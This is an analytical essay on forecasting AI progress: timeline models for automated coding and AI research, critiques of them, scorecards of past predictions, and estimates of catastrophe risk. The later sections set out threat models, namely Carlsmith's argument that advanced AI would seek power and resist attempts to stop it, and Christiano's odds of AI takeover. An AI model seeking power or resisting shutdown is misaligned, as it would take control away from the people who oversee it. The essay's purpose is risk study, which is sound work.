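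The time between the Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on research taste. A company with better taste learns more from every experiment, so progress from better taste is less limited by a shortage of chips. If AI already has good taste when the Automated Coder arrives, the SAR follows soon after.

Once a SAR exists, what happens next depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. This is the same tipping point as *r* = 1 in the algebra of the intelligence explosion. With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, and counting only improvements in taste, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median case, but the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations.

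The program draws a value for every parameter from a range the forecaster supplies, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times to get a spread of dates. Each author supplies different ranges and then adjusts the result by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

The model has 33 parameters, and a forecast may not need so many. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. It was published in February, before the evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, and gave late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. In most of its simulations, research output grew at least 300-fold by 2035, without relying on fully automated coding or superhuman research taste.

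### Placing the Automated Coder

The model's arrival date for an Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute one requires, which nobody can measure directly. The December version estimated this from METR's time horizons, but it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Kokotajlo first required an 80% time horizon of three years. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

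The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would come faster than the last, even without AI's help. When he replaced that assumption with steady exponential growth and kept his other December inputs, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two more ways to place the milestone, one of which uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so they extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. That guess is hard to check, and revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

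The authors prefer the other method, coding uplift, because they find it easier to guess how much an Automated Coder would speed up coding than what its time horizon would be. They also give a simple version that anyone can work through by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *U*<sub>0</sub> is today's uplift, *U*<sub>AC</sub> the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

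$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

There is something to be said for other values of all three inputs. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, because a METR experiment had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought those results too low, since developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. And the full AI Futures Model typically has an Automated Coder arriving at an uplift of 32, not 20. These are the dates the formula gives, counting from August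 2026:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

The last row uses Anthropic staff's own estimate of present uplift and gives a date a year earlier than Kokotajlo's version. The low estimate gives a date nearly two years later than Kokotajlo's, because getting from 1.04 to 2 takes more doublings than getting from 2 to 20. So most of the disagreement about when AI will automate coding could come from different estimates of how much it helps today. Companies could measure that help much better than they do.

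The doubling time of 3.5 months also depends on a judgement. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was well ahead of the company's long-term trend. If the trend itself had become steeper, as METR's later assessment suggests, some of the faster growth they discounted was real.

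In the full model the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the research, which brings the date forward. After adjustments by hand, the three authors published these dates for an Automated Coder in August:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
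| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and read the same evidence, yet their 90% dates are forty years apart. The model can be used to work out what a forecaster's assumptions imply, but does little to show which assumptions are right.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. I'd expect some of that agreement even if all three methods were poor, because one person, with one general sense of the timing, chose all the inputs. The authors acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

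### Curves that reach infinity

The time-horizon method has an older problem, which titotal, a computational physicist, found in the model behind *AI 2027*. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the group's code in 2025. The authors gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and every later doubling took 10% less time. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

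$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{0.1}=45\text{ months}.$$

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, moved only to 2035.

A curve like this can still be a reasonable approximation over a few years, but titotal found little evidence for choosing it. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and when titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months. Adding parameters can't fix this, because the data don't contain enough information to choose between the curves.

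titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. And in what the authors considered their better method, they described fitting a curve to benchmark scores, but the program used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had informed those choices. He checked the critique for errors before publication, accepted some of it and agreed to change the write-up.

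Later versions address part of this criticism. Lifland soon made the 10% figure uncertain instead of fixed, and the uplift method depends much less on the shape of the time-horizon curve. But the newer model is more complicated than the one titotal criticised, so the complaint about too many parameters and too few data still applies. titotal also warned that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 might be noise or a temporary boost. That pace has lasted so far, as METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the 3.5 months it found for those two years.

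### Later, then earlier, then much earlier

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 put the arrival of a superhuman coder three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Most of this change came from better modelling and only a little from new evidence about AI. Lifland attributed about two years of a five-year difference to a lower estimate of how much AI will help with research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had wrongly assumed that improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug had made its projected AI speedup of research come too early. Projecting slower growth in staff and computing power and counting experimental compute as a separate input each added another year. Changes to other estimates accounted for the rest.

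The forecasts then moved earlier. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project gave several reasons. New models had kept to the fast time-horizon trend, and the project cut its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Coding agents had also become much more useful and popular. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

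Some of the change between April and August may come from a clarified definition. Until August, the forecasters hadn't agreed whether they were predicting what would really happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technology allowed. They chose the second, which can only move dates earlier for any forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown.

For November's revision, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (If AI deserves 80% of the credit for a doubling, its share is a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The December correction had lowered the estimate of how much AI helps before full automation, and that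 reduction now looks like an overcorrection.

They responded by extending several trends separately and by filtering the full model, which means discarding every simulation that doesn't match the new evidence. The results are dates for a SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
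| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated to each level | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out some or all of the further acceleration that automation would bring, so their forecasts could be too slow. The filtered model includes it. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the filtered date later, because most of the surviving simulations had been growing even faster than that.

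Filtering would be the right approach if the model were sound and only its inputs had been off. But a result to which a model gave less than 4% is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone in August thought the model 80% likely to be sound, and that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if it was sound and a 20% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, the chance that the model is sound falls to

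$$\frac{0.8\times0.04}{0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.2}\approx 44\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the filtered date of February 2027 deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

The speed-up itself is also disputed. Tadepalli attributes 44% of the doubling to AI, which makes AI's contribution a factor of about 1.36 instead of 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 even with 80% of the credit. Most of the methods in the table also extend about a year of data from a single company, so the agreement of several on 2027 is much weaker evidence than it would be if each had its own source.

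The authors all now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The speed-up they infer from METR's report is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. However, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress on measurable predictions running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%.

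### From AI research to everything else

AI that outperforms every human at AI research might still be mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. The AI Futures Model estimates an AI's general ability from its ability at AI research, using a conversion its authors call very rough. In the model, a SAR therefore becomes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by getting better at research and applying the results.

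Tadepalli objects that METR's report has no bearing on this step. People with long timelines often reject the step because they expect AI to need outside data that a company can't produce by running more experiments on its own computers. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. He objects only to treating the report as evidence about TED-AI, and he seems right about that.

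The November forecasts require confidence that TED-AI would quickly follow a SAR. If a forecaster gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, that implies a 71% chance (0.5/0.7) that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 if a SAR arrives that year. Someone who accepts the 70% but lowers the second chance from 71% to 25% should give TED-AI about an 18% chance of arriving in 2027.

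The authors had considered bottlenecks before November. Lifland noted in August that the model assumes data improve in proportion to algorithms, and guessed that modelling data properly would make timelines a bit longer. Halstead gave a 25% chance that some unmodelled sequence of steps would keep the gap between an Automated Coder and TED-AI at six months or more. The authors also changed the model so that a company has to train a new system before it benefits from better algorithms, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. But the model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which Lifland thinks would speed up the later stages.

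Even within AI research, Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could weaken the feedback loop. He divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report convinced him that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he learned little from it about how far labour can substitute for experiments. A shortage of compute could limit progress to several times today's speed. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would have to wait for larger training runs to discover them.

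Lifland and his co-authors cite a toy model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. The model assumes that software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. Davidson says the assumption could still prove true or false, and that he is less confident of an intelligence explosion than they seem to be.

How much these bottlenecks should reassure a funder depends on what makes AI dangerous. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with or controlling it. If so, a lack of outside data might delay the automation of hospitals for years but delay the risk of a takeover by much less.

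### Individual forecasts in November 2026

Christiano gave roughly a one in three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, arrives within a year if developers don't slow down. That is close to the low end of the 35% to 65% that AI Futures Project forecasters gave for TED-AI before 2028, though his milestone may be harder to reach. He also put the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's longer-run view as a 50% chance of disaster if humanity proceeds as fast as it can.

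In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. A few months earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within a couple of months.

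Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel accepts that AI is much better at proving things than at inventing new theories, but he argues that AI companies need little new theory. In his view, they want to know which training methods work, and an AI can find many of those through persistence and by combining ideas from neighbouring fields.

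One weakness of the analogy is that new training methods are harder to check than proofs. A computer can check a proof with little compute, but testing a new training method uses scarce experimental compute, and a method that works in a small test may fail in a large one. Progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI can generate promising research ideas, but weaker evidence about how fast a company can find out which of them are right.

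One reader who used AI at work every day saw nothing like what Patel forecasts, and asked whether Patel had a real job where he used it daily too. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he largely agreed about current systems. He had argued for a year and a half that they are less productive because they learn poorly, and he still thinks it wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. But his forecast depends on automated research fixing such weaknesses, so an office worker's disappointment with today's tools is only weak evidence against it.

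Cotra made a similar but conditional forecast in the subtitle of a post on METR's report, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks many people are now making updates they should have made months earlier, and worries that some have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

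These forecasts aren't independent evidence for short timelines, because nearly all of them respond to the same METR report and the forecasters help each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on significant parts of his essay.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a sceptic can accept all three directions and still expect everything to take much longer.

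In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil still expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The two agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that the world needs a plan either way.

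## How past forecasts have fared

It will be years before anyone can check whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right about full automation, but the dates for many smaller predictions have now passed. Over the last two years, AI's abilities improved faster than most forecasters expected. Predictions about AI's effects on workplaces were more often too early.

### Abilities arrived sooner than expected

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen.

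Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and many of the forecasts he scored come from there:

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most panelists | 3 hours | Reached in spring 2026 |
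| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panelists | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most panelists', and he didn't expect scores near 97% until 2030.

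The time-horizon forecast had a reasonable basis. In late 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* extended METR's trend and got the same three hours for the end of 2026. The panelists in effect predicted that the trend would continue, but it became steeper.

The timing of Todd's review may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. By April, a forecast for the end of 2026 can already have proved too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Todd thinks one of his own forecasts, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, may prove too high. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for the review's timing to explain.

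Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

One way to allow for this is to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem, *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of the percentage. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another nine months at that rate gives a score of about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, and starting from that score gives only 55%. The method looks accurate partly because the starting point was chosen after the result was known.

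The biggest miss was in mathematics. The 2024 Expert Survey, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

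LEAP's experts came closer. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert in 2025 gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter put the chance at around 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

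The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen was much closer. By the summer of 2026, AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professional forecasters still ahead of the best bots on Metaculus, but by so little that it could easily be luck.

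### The AI Digest survey

The best-documented test so far covers a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people responded. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and their views were not typical. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

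Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
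| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of the benchmarks, especially given how much scores rose in a year. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score of 24%, reached by the end of 2024, had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

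Respondents did worse on AI's effects. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Their starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. But they expected far more public concern about AI than there was.

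### *AI 2027* against events

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put many numbers in *AI 2027*, partly so that they could check it later. In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they checked had moved, on average, at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A quantity that took sixteen months to reach the level the scenario gave it after twelve would count as 75%. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead to be two months at most.

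By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Revenue had moved much further ahead of the scenario. Todd points out that the scenario projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects by then, but there was no sign of that. The scenario's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, the same mistake the AI Digest respondents made.

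The rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may be partly because the authors dropped old predictions in August, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the missed SWE-bench prediction. The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the first grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, but the fifteen individual predictions, seven of which were about computing power, had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for AI's effect on research speed looked slow mainly because the authors had lowered their own estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

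Others have reached fairly similar verdicts. *AI 2027 Tracker* counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind. The rest are only starting to emerge or are too early to test. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that also predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three are on track, four are unresolved, and one, that openly available models would fade, is clearly wrong.

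Kokotajlo also uses the grading to forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the gradings so far cover years in which the scenario mostly continued existing trends. Its controversial part is the sudden acceleration in 2027, and a forecaster could predict 2026 revenue correctly and still be wrong about that acceleration.

### Company leaders and the workplace

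AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) presents prominent predictions less favorably than Todd does. The site uses language models to check its verdicts. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only one had come true, which was Yudkowsky's prediction, in a bet with Christiano, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

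In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Two heads of AI companies also made predictions for 2025 that failed. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

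Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't happened. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how useful it is. AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff kept, yet they said it sped them up by only 20% to 40%.

The site collects the most attention-grabbing AI predictions, so its success rate of one in five is not a fair estimate of how reliable AI predictions are overall. The annual State of AI Report has made 69 year-ahead predictions since 2018, and grades 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its authors choose the questions and mark the answers, so these grades may overstate their accuracy.

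Altman's prediction about agents looks more early than baseless. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Using agents also doesn't guarantee more finished work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

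Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. They deserve only modest credit, since "little will change" is usually a safe forecast over a year or two. The lack of a large effect is also consistent with AGI arriving either early or late. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI transforms research before it transforms the economy, so ordinary GDP figures in 2026 are weak evidence against that scenario.

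Anthropic's most important prediction is still open. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research gave this a 6% chance and proposed treating it as clearly false if AI obviously can't automate AI research, or most remote office work, by July 2027. Todd's rule for company leaders' forecasts is to allow up to three times as long as they say. Under that rule, a six-month forecast could slip by up to a year, while a two-year forecast made in March 2025 could slip by up to four years, from March 2027 to March 2031.

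### What short-range accuracy says about AGI

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that HLMI is on track for 2030, because respondents who expected it after 2030 predicted the year's AI progress about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI suggests this is because forecasters like Lifland and Erdil can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by many years about how close those scores bring AI to replacing people.

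AI passed the human experts' score on RE-Bench in 2025, but a year later companies still needed human researchers. The benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike work on millions of lines of existing code. Progress in mathematics is a reason not to rely too heavily on this difference. Todd expected a wide gap between solving benchmark problems and making original discoveries, but AI went from one to the other within a year.

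Even a large error on several questions may say little about who is right in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
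| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts'. That would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. If one surprise decided all four, the chance of all of them happening would equal the chance of the least likely one, and the experts' advantage would shrink to less than 4 to 1.

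Over all 38 questions settled so far, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Participants' accuracy also had no clear relation to their views on existential risk, so these scores are almost no help in deciding whose probability of catastrophe to trust.

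It is tempting to conclude from so many slow forecasts that the next ones will be too slow as well. But a consistent forecaster can't expect to revise in a known direction. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after seeing new evidence *E*:

$$P(A)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(A\mid E)\bigr].$$

If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance but expects next year's evidence to raise that to 60% on average, they should say 60% now.

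The direction of past revisions has been a poor guide to the direction of later ones. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters who published several dates. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During the rest of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. When forecasts repeatedly underestimate the pace of progress, the sensible response is to find the mistake and correct it once. Todd had corrected two such mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

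## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 range from about one in five million to more than three in four. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, as Todd did to find the mistakes in his own forecasts. Funders still need an estimate, because the size of the risk limits how much safety spending can reduce it.

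### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, breaks its argument into steps that readers can dispute one at a time. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware).

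A system like this would have a reason to seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with most goals. If its goal were bad and people lost control of it, it would resist their attempts to stop it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
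|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

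Carlsmith weighed two considerations in giving 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems. Developers select systems for their behaviour in training and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and ordinary testing should expose many faults unless the system hides them. Carlsmith also expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. Even an accident that did $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of humans losing all power.

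In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His original numbers also imply a probability of catastrophe given arrival, which a funder needs to combine with a timeline. Dividing the original total of 5.1% by the 65% probability of arrival gives about 8%. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises and keeps the other four numbers gets about 10%. Those four might need to change too, since Carlsmith had noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling such systems.

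### Problems with a long chain

Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases the estimated probability of catastrophe to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to under 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from 1% to 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

There is also a reason to expect the answer to be too low. To judge a late premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which all the earlier ones came true, and work out what else would be true of it. Suppose disaster requires governments and companies to fail three times. They are equally likely to be competent, with a 20% chance of failing each time, or incompetent, with an 80% chance. Each failure looks 50% likely by itself, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But a first failure is evidence of incompetence,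 so the second failure then has a 68% chance and the third 76%. The true probability of disaster is

$$0.5\times0.2^3+0.5\times0.8^3=26\%.$$

Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. Carlsmith acknowledged both problems, but replied that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do depend on many conditions.

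In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he thought the fallacy had affected Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave these premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that this was still a bit low. Most of his hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would take longer than he expected.

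Soares and Lifland both objected to treating only disaster as needing a long list of conditions, because survival has conditions too. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the probability that at least one does is about 40%. But developers use similar methods and can learn from each other's near misses, so assuming independence overstates the risk.

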